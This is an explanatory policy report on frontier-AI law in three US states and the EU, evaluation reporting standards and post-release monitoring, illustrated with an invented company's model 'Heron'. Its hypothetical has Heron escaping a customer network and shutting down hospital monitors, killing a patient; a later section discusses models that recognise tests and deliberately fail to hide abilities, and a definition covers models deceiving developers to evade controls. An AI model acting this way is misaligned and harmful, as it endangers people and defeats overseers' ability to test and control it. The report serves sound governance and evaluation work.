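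The three states require frontier developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a model. Deployment means making the model available to third parties for use, but doesn't include giving it to an outside evaluator. A smaller frontier developer need only give its website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all of this in an ordinary system card.

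A developer may publish the report at the same time as it releases the model, so the laws don't guarantee outsiders any time to object before release. It must publish a new report only for a new model or a "substantially modified" one, and it explains in its own framework how it decides which modifications are substantial.

This leaves out cases like the scanner in the Larkfield example. Because customers had attached the scanner to Heron, Larkfield had neither a new model nor an incident to report when it found that Heron was now more dangerous. The state laws would not require Larkfield to tell anyone unless its framework promised an update. They do prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might stop Larkfield from presenting its old score as current.

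Under the EU Code, the finding would reach officials through a Model Report. A signatory must give this report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, by the time it places the model on the market. The report describes the model, how the developer assessed and reduced the risks, and why the developer considers them acceptable. The AI Office can accept the report up to 15 business days late if the developer is acting in good faith and supplies an interim report.

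The developer must update the Model Report once it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. The Code's examples include access to new tools, a change in how people use the model, a serious incident, and better test methods that cast doubt on earlier results. Larkfield would have to reassess Heron with the scanner attached within a reasonable time, and send the AI Office the updated report within five business days of confirming it. If Larkfield had added the scanner itself, it would have had to finish the update before offering the change to customers. The Code also generally requires an update at least every six months for a developer's most capable models, with exceptions such as a model that has not changed.

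The state laws have an advantage when a company keeps a model in-house. Suppose Larkfield trains a successor, Heron 2, and uses it for a year to write code without releasing it. Larkfield does not have to produce a transparency report, or a Model Report, because it has not placed Heron 2 on the market. But California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a quarterly summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use.

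As in the Biden order, the word "any" weakens the requirement, because a company that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. The framework must cover risks from internal use, which reduces the problem if the company commits itself to regular assessments. In California, a developer can also replace the three-month interval with another "reasonable schedule" by writing to the office. New York must agree to any change of schedule, and Illinois's text also refers to its agency's agreement.

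The Illinois requirements for a framework and an annual outside audit begin on 1 January 2028, but the clauses on transparency reports and incidents have no start date of their own and so appear to apply from 2027. For a year, a large developer may therefore have to summarise risk assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. It will probably use the one it wrote for California.

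### A law and a code that companies choose to sign

Articles 53 and 55 bind every company within their scope, but the Code of Practice binds only companies that sign it. Even for them, a breach of the Code is not automatically a breach of the Act. The Code's main value is that signatories can rely on it to show that they meet Article 55 until the EU adopts a harmonised technical standard. Companies that do not sign must satisfy the Commission by other adequate means.

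When the Code opened for signature in 2025, most leading Western developers signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta still has to evaluate a model with systemic risk and report serious incidents. It can use its own timetable and format instead of the Code's, but it has to defend them. The Commission can take a company's commitments under the Code into account when setting a fine.

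This arrangement lets the EU put a lot of detail into a document that is easier to revise than a statute. It also makes that detail easier to contest, because a company that has not signed could argue that a six-month update is only one of several good methods. The American states instead put their deadlines for reporting incidents in statutes, so those deadlines apply whether or not a developer agrees with them.

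### A serious incident on a Monday at noon

Suppose Larkfield earned $600 million last year, trained Heron with 2 × 10^26 operations and has signed the EU Code. A customer tells Heron to repair faulty software on the customer's network. Heron leaves that network without being told to, enters a Dublin hospital's system and shuts down the monitors in one ward, and a patient dies. At noon on Monday 1 March 2027, a Larkfield engineer realises from the logs that Heron did it.

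All three states treat "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. Their laws do not define the phrase, but this case fits any ordinary meaning of it. The laws also do not specify that the harm must happen in the state.

If monitors are still off and other patients are in danger, Larkfield has until noon on **Tuesday 2 March** to tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction. All three states set the same 24-hour deadline, and none specifies what the warning must contain. Larkfield should presumably say where the danger is and how to stop it.

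Larkfield must report by noon on **Thursday 4 March** to New York's new office and, in Illinois, to both the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. In Illinois, the 72 hours start when a developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. In New York, they start on the same test or on a determination that an incident has occurred, so Larkfield cannot safely wait for its investigation to end. The notice can be short. On the states' reporting forms, a developer gives the date, the reason the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and says whether internal use was involved. Larkfield could write that Heron left a customer's network without authorisation, disabled monitors at a hospital and caused a death, that this was a loss of control, and that the model was in commercial use. It can amend the report as it learns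 more.

Under the EU Code, the reporting deadline depends on the type of harm and runs from when the developer learns of its model's involvement. Developers have ten days to report a death and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack. Larkfield should therefore report to the AI Office by **Saturday 6 March**. If the attack had seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, the deadline would have been Wednesday 3 March.

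Larkfield must include much more in its first notice to the AI Office than in the states' forms. It must give the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement, what the company has done, and what it recommends that officials do. A root-cause analysis can come later. Larkfield then updates the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final report within 60 days of the resolution. A company that had not signed the Code would have to report "without undue delay" but would have no fixed deadline.

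California's deadline is **Tuesday 16 March**, 15 days after discovery, and its form requires the same four items as New York's. By then Larkfield would already have told officials in Illinois, New York and Brussels.

A small change of facts would remove the duty to report in all three states. In the earlier example, a customer used Heron to get into a clinic's booking server. Nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion and a person was in charge, so the event is probably not a critical safety incident. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, also falls outside that clause of the definition unless it leads to death or injury. California's whistleblower protections use a broader version of the clause that includes property damage, so an employee may be protected for raising an event that the company need not report. The remaining category covers a model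 that, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around controls. It requires no injury but applies only if the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The California and EU rules share some gaps. Gomez and colleagues found that neither regime requires near misses to be reported or provides a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to count (summarised in Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). A hundred break-ins at clinics could reveal more about a model than one disaster, but an authority might not hear of any of them.

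### What California still has to decide

Much of SB 53's effect will depend on how officials apply it. A November 2026 Carnegie Endowment study by Ziosi and others examines three choices they face: which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how to sort information about incidents by urgency. The study matters partly because two of its writers have since joined organizations that may use it, one the Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under the law, and the other Anthropic, which must submit them.

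By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, which determine who the law covers. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify it. Developers can predict how much computing power they will use because they plan their training runs, but the amount is hard for outsiders to verify because few developers publish it. The legislature would have to enact any change the department recommends.

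The statute lists ten subjects but gives officials little else for judging whether a framework is detailed enough. A framework that names a test, a score and a consequence is useful to readers but creates legal risk for the company, for the reasons given in the last section. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois's audits partly address that objection.

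The Office of Emergency Services must review every incident report from a developer and may review those from the public. It will have to decide how quickly to read them, whom to warn and what to do with reports that seem alarming but don't meet the definition of an incident. Developers have 15 days to report incidents that don't threaten imminent death or injury, so the office is poorly placed to give early warning of them. Its first annual summary of incidents, anonymised and aggregated, is due from January 2027.

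The Carnegie study also says California will need to respond to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of developing their successors. SB 53 was not designed to address this. Much of that work could happen inside a company before any release, when the quarterly summary would be the state's main regular source of information.

### Where federal policy stands

As of December 2026, no federal statute requires frontier developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities, publish the results or report incidents. Neither the June order on voluntary testing nor the September White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors creates such a requirement. A developer that misses the 31 December deadline for hiring auditors may face embarrassment but would not break any law.

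Whether the three federal bills mentioned earlier become law depends as much on the president as on the new Congress. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin, a podcast host who argues for strict rules, expects Democrats to hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, but overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. He sees signs of that much support for narrower measures such as mandatory incident reporting to Congress, which would be a modest version of what three states already require.

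The federal government has also actively opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI developers, according to CSIS. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 remained in force.

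An override by Congress looks unlikely for now. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin reports hearing in Washington that it is "basically off the table" for the rest of this session. He considers a court challenge the bigger risk. His sources are private, but the seat count in the new Congress supports his account. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that California is considering the stronger rules Newsom proposed in November, which would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement.

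California and New York can each designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to their own, and developers can then comply with the state rule by following the federal one. Developers would still have to send New York copies of the reports. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if it also requires independent audits, so a federal law that required only reporting would not displace the Illinois duties unless Congress expressly said so.

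### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Most countries have no company of this kind to regulate. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty "middle-power" jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer but have some influence as markets or rule-makers. They used SB 53's threshold to decide which developers count as frontier, so France and Canada are classed as middle powers even though Mistral and Cohere are based there. The working paper covers individual provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating and verifying models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents.

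Sixteen of the twenty have provisions in at least three of the four areas, and eleven have provisions in all four. But only five have more than one provision in every area, and only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. The researchers found no jurisdiction outside the EU that legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

Where duties exist, they mostly fall on companies that deploy or buy AI systems, and four in five of the bodies involved had mandates that predate general-purpose AI. A bank regulator, for example, can ask a bank about the model it uses, but that gives it no power to ask the developer for the test results. Prohibitions are nearly four times as likely to address how a system is used as what it can do, so officials often have to wait for harm before they can act. Many governments have set up bodies that can evaluate models, but almost none of those bodies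 has the power to act on its findings.

Whether the EU's rules will protect people elsewhere is disputed. Schwab and colleagues report the argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give full documentation only to Europeans, because paperwork is cheap to vary between markets. The opposing argument is that signatories will follow the Code's safety measures worldwide, because the measures apply to the model itself, which is too expensive to customise for each market. Both arguments can be true. A safeguard trained into Heron for European customers would also be in the model that a hospital in Nairobi uses, but the Model Report would go to Brussels, and Kenya's government would have no right to read it. Kenya and Nigeria are now drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the sample.

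## What an evaluation report must contain

The American state laws require large developers to summarise their risk assessments and the results, but largely leave the detail to the developer. Larkfield, the invented company from earlier sections, could write that its model Heron took over a mock hospital network in 6 of 20 attempts with safeguards off. A hospital's head of security couldn't tell from that sentence which version of Heron Larkfield tested, what tools it had, whether a human professional would have succeeded twice in 20 attempts or every time, or what score would have stopped the release.

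### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist of what a reader needs from an evaluation report. It was informed by comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum version of a criterion and a full point for the complete version. STREAM covers question sets about chemical and biological weapons, but much of it also applies to other tests.

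A report must identify the threat: who the attacker is, what they are trying to do and which of the model's abilities would help. It must state what scores would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability, and whether the developer chose those scores before running the test. It must also include a sample question and answer, with dangerous details blacked out if necessary.

Under STREAM, a report should also state the number of questions, the format of the answers, and who wrote the questions and marked the answers. These details can change the result. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's report on its model o3. On a virology test, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick one right answer from a list, so a reader of the report could easily have concluded that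 o3 was no better at virology than o1. SecureBio, which designed the test, later had both models pick out every right answer, which is harder. o3 then scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

The developer must describe how it elicited the model's abilities, including the exact model version, the safeguards in force, the prompts and tools, and the limits on time and computing. If it tested an earlier version than the one it released, it must estimate how much their abilities differ. The results should include the average score, the number of runs, and a measure of uncertainty such as a 95% interval, which is the range of underlying success rates that fit the result reasonably well. They should usually also include the best score, because an attacker can ask many times and keep the one answer that works.

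A report must also give a baseline for its scores, preferably the performance of human experts. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared it only with other Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether its scores were cause for concern. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from published sources, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others. The virology comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken the harder version of the test.

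The report must explain how the developer reached its conclusion from the scores and what evidence would have changed that conclusion. It must also disclose any notable disagreements among the evaluators and how much time the safety team had to consider the results before release.

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which were among the most detailed of their time. At least one of the three partly met 16 of the 23 criteria on their summary chart. None gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation or a concrete statement of what would have overturned its conclusions. The three researchers, who also helped write STREAM, thought that reporting was becoming more detailed. Still, failing to state what would overturn a conclusion is a serious omission, because readers then cannot tell whether the developer changed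 its standard after seeing the score.

STREAM grades the reporting and leaves readers to judge the quality of the test, so a developer could get full marks for candidly reporting a bad test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a newer reporting scheme, starts at an earlier stage, with whether the evaluators publicly registered their design before they built the test.

For Heron, a short entry that covers the main points might look like this. The details are invented.

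| What the reader needs | What Larkfield could write |
|---|---|
| **Model version** | Final build of Heron, with refusal training and filters removed for one set of attempts; the other set used the release version |
| **Threat** | Criminals of modest skill who have one employee's password and want to take over a hospital network |
| **Elicitation** | Command line and six free tools, no commercial scanner; eight hours per attempt; two engineers spent three weeks improving the prompts |
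| **Attempts** | 20 with safeguards off and 20 with them on, each from a fresh start |
| **Human baseline** | Five professional testers had the same tools and time; four took over the network |
| **Threshold** | Success in a quarter of attempts with safeguards off, which Larkfield lodged with an outside body before testing |
| **Result and uncertainty** | Off: 6 of 20 (95% interval 12 to 54%). On: 0 of 20 (0 to 17%) |
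| **Reasoning** | Heron exceeded the threshold, so Larkfield tightened its filters and account checks. With fewer than five successes it would have kept the existing ones |

The interval for 6 out of 20 includes rates well below 25%, so Heron's result relative to the threshold might be due to luck. A framework should therefore specify whether its threshold applies to the observed score or to the upper end of the interval. Under the upper-end rule, which is more cautious, two successes in 20 would have crossed Larkfield's threshold, because the interval for that result reaches 32%.

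### What counts as an attempt

A report needs to interpret a score of zero harmful answers with particular care. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much reassurance such a score can give. Suppose a model answers 520 harmful prompts, the size of a widely used public test, without giving a harmful answer. If its true rate of harmful answers were 1 in 100, it would have only a 0.5% chance of this result. The chance would be 59% at a rate of 1 in 1,000 and 95% at 1 in 10,000. The result is therefore good evidence against a rate as high as 1 in 100, but almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000. The developer could claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 174.

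Kaur works for a security company's research lab and acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and dates from 1983. It is useful for a report because a developer can calculate before the test what it could claim from a clean result.

That calculation assumes independent attempts, and developers can easily overcount them. An expert who sends a model a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, has made one attempt. Similar questions are not fully independent either. If Larkfield's 500 questions about software flaws came in 50 families of ten, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, they would be equivalent to about 263 independent questions under Kaur's formula.

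In its report on Claude 2, Anthropic said that the model had given a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. But the company had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not say how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is the rate that matters to users.

### Stating the assumptions

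Larkfield's table describes the test, but a reader also needs to know what must be true for the test to tell her anything about a real hospital. This is the purpose of Barnett and Thiergart's proposal that developers declare and justify their assumptions. Suppose Larkfield concludes from its 0 out of 20 that ordinary customers cannot use Heron to take over a hospital network. It would have to declare at least the following:

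- Criminals of modest skill would attack hospitals in ways that the mock network allows.
- A model that cannot take over the mock network cannot take over a real one.
- Heron had tools at least as good as those that such criminals would give it.

The assumption about tools proved false when customers later attached a scanner. If Larkfield had published that assumption, a reader who works in hospital security might have objected at once, and Larkfield's own staff would have known what to look for in the logs. Declaring an assumption is useful even if nobody can prove it, because other people then know what to check.

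Barnett and Thiergart add a separate list for claims about future models. Developers often plan to watch for a skill that should appear before a dangerous one, and to strengthen their safeguards when they see it. This assumes that the earlier skill is a prerequisite for the dangerous one and that the gap between them is wide enough for a test to fall inside it. Barnett and Thiergart do not think anyone can currently establish either point rigorously. A developer that relies on such a warning should at least say how often it tests and how much a model could improve between tests.

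Barnett and Thiergart want developers to keep testing even when an assumption lacks support. The developer should report the result without offering it as proof of safety. This rule seems workable even for a regulator that would never order the halt to development they also recommend.

### Why both sets of results are needed

Evaluators get pre-mitigation results by testing a model with its safeguards off, and post-mitigation results by testing it with them on. Pre-mitigation results matter even when the released model has safeguards, because someone could bypass them or steal the model.

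Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, compared four models to show why a report needs both kinds of evaluation. They measured knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, innocuous enough that the models hardly ever refused to answer. To measure safeguards, they had an AI model rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe, and used an automated grader to judge how often each model complied.

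| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Compliance with unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | about 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | about 45% | 10–15% |

An evaluation report must cover both what a model knows and how often it complies with unsafe requests. GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous if judged only by their knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with unsafe requests several times as often. Like Claude and Gemini, o1 refused most of these requests, but it knew more chemistry than they did, so anyone who stole it or broke its safeguards would gain more.

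A regulator can also use the two figures together to choose a remedy for each model. If it considered 60% on the chemistry questions too high, OpenAI would have to strengthen GPT-4o's refusals before releasing it in any form. OpenAI could offer o1 through a controlled service but would have to guard against theft and prevent customers from retraining the model. Claude and Gemini might be safe enough to release openly. If the regulator accepted scores of up to 80%, all four models could be released, but GPT-4o's weak refusals would still be a warning about its successors.

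The experiment is more useful as an illustration of the argument than as a measurement of the models, all of which are now old. A compliance rate of 10–15% means four to six requests out of 39. The researchers also had no access to versions without safeguards, so they inferred what the models knew from the released versions. Developers can test versions without safeguards, but they need to say how they produced the version they call unsafeguarded. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta's models "without guardrails" still refused some requests. Removing refusals can also damage a model. McCaslin and colleagues note that on two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests, o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them.

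Post-mitigation results, such as the refusal rate, are worth reporting even for a model that lacks the knowledge to help a poisoner. Bowen and colleagues argue that the refusal rate still shows whether the developer's safeguards are likely to hold when a later model does have the knowledge. These results are less urgent for a weak model, since it may not matter whether it refuses a request it could not help with, but they take little effort to collect and the next model may arrive within months.

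### Three successes in ten, then six

In April 2026, Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested it on a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates it would take a human 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a later version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. Both versions had the same name, so a reader who knew only the name could not tell which result applied.

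The exact 95% confidence interval for 3 successes in 10 attempts is about 7% to 65%. The lower end is the success rate at which a model would get three or more successes only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which it would get three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. For 6 successes in 10 attempts, the interval is about 26% to 88%.

The intervals overlap too much for these two scores to show that the later version was better, let alone twice as good. If the two versions were equally able and had nine successes between them, chance alone would give the later one six or more about 18% of the time. AISI would have needed around 40 attempts with each version to have a good chance of detecting a real difference between 30% and 60%. However, the later version also completed a second simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had never done, and this suggests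 an improvement. A careful evaluator would report that the later version was probably stronger, by an unknown amount.

Even the first result supports a firm claim about capability, because three successes prove that the model can finish the attack. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could by itself attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them.

These results don't show how often the model would succeed against a real company, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The interval reflects only chance variation across ten attempts on this network and doesn't account for differences between the simulation and a real network. An attacker could also try more than once. If failures went unnoticed and each attempt was independent, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be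 29% at the lower end of the first interval and over 99% at the upper end.

### One biology trial, two stories

A larger study can leave even more room for selective reporting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. About half, chosen at random, could use leading AI models as well as the internet, while the rest had only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked on tasks that model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome, registered before the trial began, was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

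Four of the 77 novices with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). A developer that wanted to reassure the public could truthfully report that novices with AI did slightly worse, without mentioning that the difference was one person or that two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order.

An alarming report would be just as easy to write. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely.

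These figures all come from the same paper, but the researchers chose them at different times and in different ways. They fixed the main outcome in advance but designed the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The significant result for growing cells applies only to people who kept attending. Among everyone who started, the result was 69% against 55%, which narrowly missed significance (P = 0.059). With four tasks after the introductory one and two ways of counting participants, there were eight overlapping chances to find a striking result.

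The main outcome still does not show that AI made no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The ratio between the two groups was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with both a large reduction and more than a doubling. The interval for the pooled estimate, 0.74 to 2.62, also includes no effect.

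*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that researchers in studies of this kind decide beforehand what increase would be dangerous, then test whether the data rule it out. Both intervals exclude a threefold increase but not a 50% increase, so the conclusion depends on which threshold officials choose. A report that says only "no significant difference" does not show whether the data rule out a dangerous increase.

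An evaluation report must also disclose any changes to the evaluation plan. Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for producing a virus to a fifth of its original level after their trial ended but before they learned who had been in which group, and they said so in the paper. If a developer made the same change privately, outsiders could not tell whether it was a sensible correction or was made to get a convenient result.

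A fair summary might say that novices with access to mid-2025 models completed the main task about as rarely as novices without access, that the trial was too small to rule out a doubling of the completion rate, and that a later analysis suggested a modest but uncertain benefit. It should add that newer models or better-trained users might do better. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to examine. The researchers warn against treating their estimate as a worst case.

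### When testers get less than the model can give

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. When AISI measures trends in cyber skills, it limits each task to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Under that limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth on every attempt. AISI discloses that the limit understates what models can do and explains that it keeps results comparable over time. A developer that made the same disclosure could use a restricted test without misleading anyone.

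Small shortfalls in testing can add up, as *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of academic evaluations, illustrates with a simple calculation. If testers fall short in nine independent respects, such as prompting and tools, and each shortfall lowers the model's measured performance by 5%, the test captures only 63% of what the model can do. If each lowers it by 10%, the figure is 39%. Real shortfalls interact and can partly compensate for one another, so nobody should use these figures to correct a score.

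A list of techniques is not enough to show that elicitation was adequate. Stelling and colleagues, who wanted the effort tied to a particular attacker, gave one framework half marks because it named prompt engineering, extra training and tools but did not show that these matched what attackers would do. Larkfield could say how much time and money it expects a criminal group to spend and show that its testers spent more. It could also plot Heron's success against the computing budget. If success is still rising when the budget runs out, the report should say that the model's limit is unknown. AISI did this for Mythos Preview, which was still improving at 100 million tokens.

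Kaur suggests checking the test on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Larkfield could train a copy of Heron to attack hospital networks, then see how often its usual procedure detects the skill. It would also need to know how often the procedure flags an acceptable model. In Kaur's illustration, a procedure flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it doesn't flag a model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to a ninth of what they were. If it flagged 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, the odds would fall by only a third. Kaur says laboratories routinely build models with known dangerous abilities for such checks but almost never publish how often their tests catch them.

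### When a model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. It might refuse a request it would accept from a customer, or deliberately fail a task it could complete. Better prompts and a larger budget do not necessarily help, because the model may be using its skills to hide the ability the testers are looking for.

More attempts may not help either. If Heron concludes early on that it is being tested and adopts a single strategy for the whole evaluation, all 500 questions measure that same strategy, and the narrow interval around its score would give false confidence. The check with a specially trained copy can fail in the same way, since the copy may show its skill while Heron conceals it. Kaur considers this the most serious form of the problem, because a failed test would be weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

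Larkfield can still help readers judge the risk. It can describe how the mock hospital differs from a real one, report how often Heron's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test, and compare Heron's results on an obviously artificial network with those on a more realistic copy. It can also say what access the evaluators had. *Evaluation Cards* asks whether they could only exchange messages with the model or could also examine its weights or internal activity.

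None of this can prove that Heron behaved normally, because a model might recognise a test without writing that down, and might recognise both versions of the network as tests. Different results on the two versions would be a clear warning, but similar results would be only mildly reassuring. A developer whose model often recognises tests should therefore give the model's failures less weight in its report, and state what other evidence it is relying on to call the model safe.

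## Monitoring systems after release and inside the company

A test before release covers one version of a model, with one set of tools and safeguards, as it behaved for the people testing it. All of this can change after release. Larkfield, the invented company from earlier sections, might train its model Heron further, loosen a filter that annoys customers, or rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. Customers attach tools and find uses the testers never considered. Ziosi and colleagues note that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, particularly for frontier systems, whose abilities depend on context, prompts, tools and the systems around them. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, records of ordinary use may be the best evidence of how it normally behaves.

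### Who can see what

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) sorts information about AI in use into three kinds. Integration and usage data show which companies have built a model into their products, in which industries and countries, and how heavily they use it. Application data show what people do with those products. Impact and incident data cover harm, near misses, and slower effects such as changes in employment.

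A different organisation usually holds each kind of data. The host, whose servers run the model, has the integration data. The company that built the application knows most about how people use it, although the host also processes those requests. Victims are often the first to report an incident. OpenAI develops, hosts and sells ChatGPT, so it has access to much of this data itself. Mistral, by contrast, trained a model that Microsoft hosts and that other companies build into their own products.

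Suppose a hospital contractor sells an application that combines Heron with a network scanner, and a clinic's booking server fails. The host has requests full of scanner output, the contractor knows which networks it had permission to scan, and the clinic knows only that its server is down. None of the three can tell alone whether Heron caused the failure, so Stein and colleagues want governments to link the three kinds of information. They compare this with the US Food and Drug Administration, which combines data on whole populations with reports from individual doctors, and can then add a warning label to a drug or withdraw it.

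They also list figures that governments could request now, including usage by industry and region, what people use a model for, and how often applications give it tools. The figure on tools would have been the most useful for Heron. Companies may object that competitors could use the figures by industry to find gaps in the market.

A government could collect some of this information itself, as the American road-safety regulator does for vehicles, or require companies to monitor and report it. *AI Model Registries* (2024) observes that relying on companies uses systems they already have but gives officials less oversight of the process. The laws described earlier all take this approach, which is probably unavoidable while the companies have the logs and most of the expertise.

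A developer loses much of this information when it releases a model's weights for anyone to download. A cloud company that hosts the model still has usage data, but nobody receives data from people who run it on their own hardware. The developer cannot count those users, see what tools they attach or tell whether they have removed the safeguards. Requiring the developer to monitor the model would therefore produce little information, which makes the evaluation before release more important. Open release does help monitoring in one way, because the developer cannot secretly alter a copy that somebody has already downloaded.

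### Updates that nobody announces

A company that serves a model from its own computers can change it at any time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined how well outsiders can follow such changes. It scored nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, on 29 questions. These covered whether customers can choose a version that will stay fixed, whether the company announces changes in behaviour, and whether its safety evaluation names the version tested. The paper also scored seven hosting services, such as Amazon's Bedrock, on four further questions.

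The nine companies got an average of 44% of the available points. Meta scored 22%, while OpenAI and Cohere each scored between 62% and 63%. Seven companies published numerical safety results, but none let outsiders match a published evaluation to the model it was serving.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, for example, gives results for systems called "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers can request dated versions, such as the one from 7 August 2025, but the card does not say which dated version produced which results. Anthropic came closest to showing that the model it tested is the one customers use. Its card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that Anthropic evaluated the final released version, and the name of that version stays fixed. But some of the card's dangerous-capability figures are the highest from several internal versions, and outsiders cannot confirm that the model served under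 that name has the weights, system prompt and filters that Anthropic tested.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases over nineteen months. Eight of the nine companies keep a public log of changes, but the logs mostly record launches and prices, and only two flag changes that affect safety. The same GPT-5 model can also behave differently on Microsoft's Azure service than on OpenAI's own, because Azure adds content filters by default that OpenAI's service does not have.

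Outsiders could test for changes, but six of the nine companies have terms that forbid benchmarking or restrict competitors' use in ways that could cover benchmarking. Cohere, which has one of the two highest scores in the study, has one of the clearest bans.

The study does not show how often companies make silent updates or whether these updates make models more dangerous. It covers only what outsiders can see, and one person did the scoring, although a co-author checked the evidence. A low score is therefore not proof of bad conduct. But neither a hospital reading Larkfield's year-old system card nor an official without access to the company's records could tell whether the card still describes Heron.

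Replicate, one of the seven hosts, already provides part of the solution. It labels each version with a content hash, a fingerprint computed from the files, and keeps old versions available. Users still have to trust the host to run the version it names, but an auditor with access to the servers could check. Larkfield could give every combination of weights, system prompt, filters and tools its own number, print that number in its transparency report and return it with every answer from Heron.

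### Triggers and timetables

Few laws or codes specify how large a change must be before a developer has to test again. Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing words such as "material" with three triggers, each with its own consequence.

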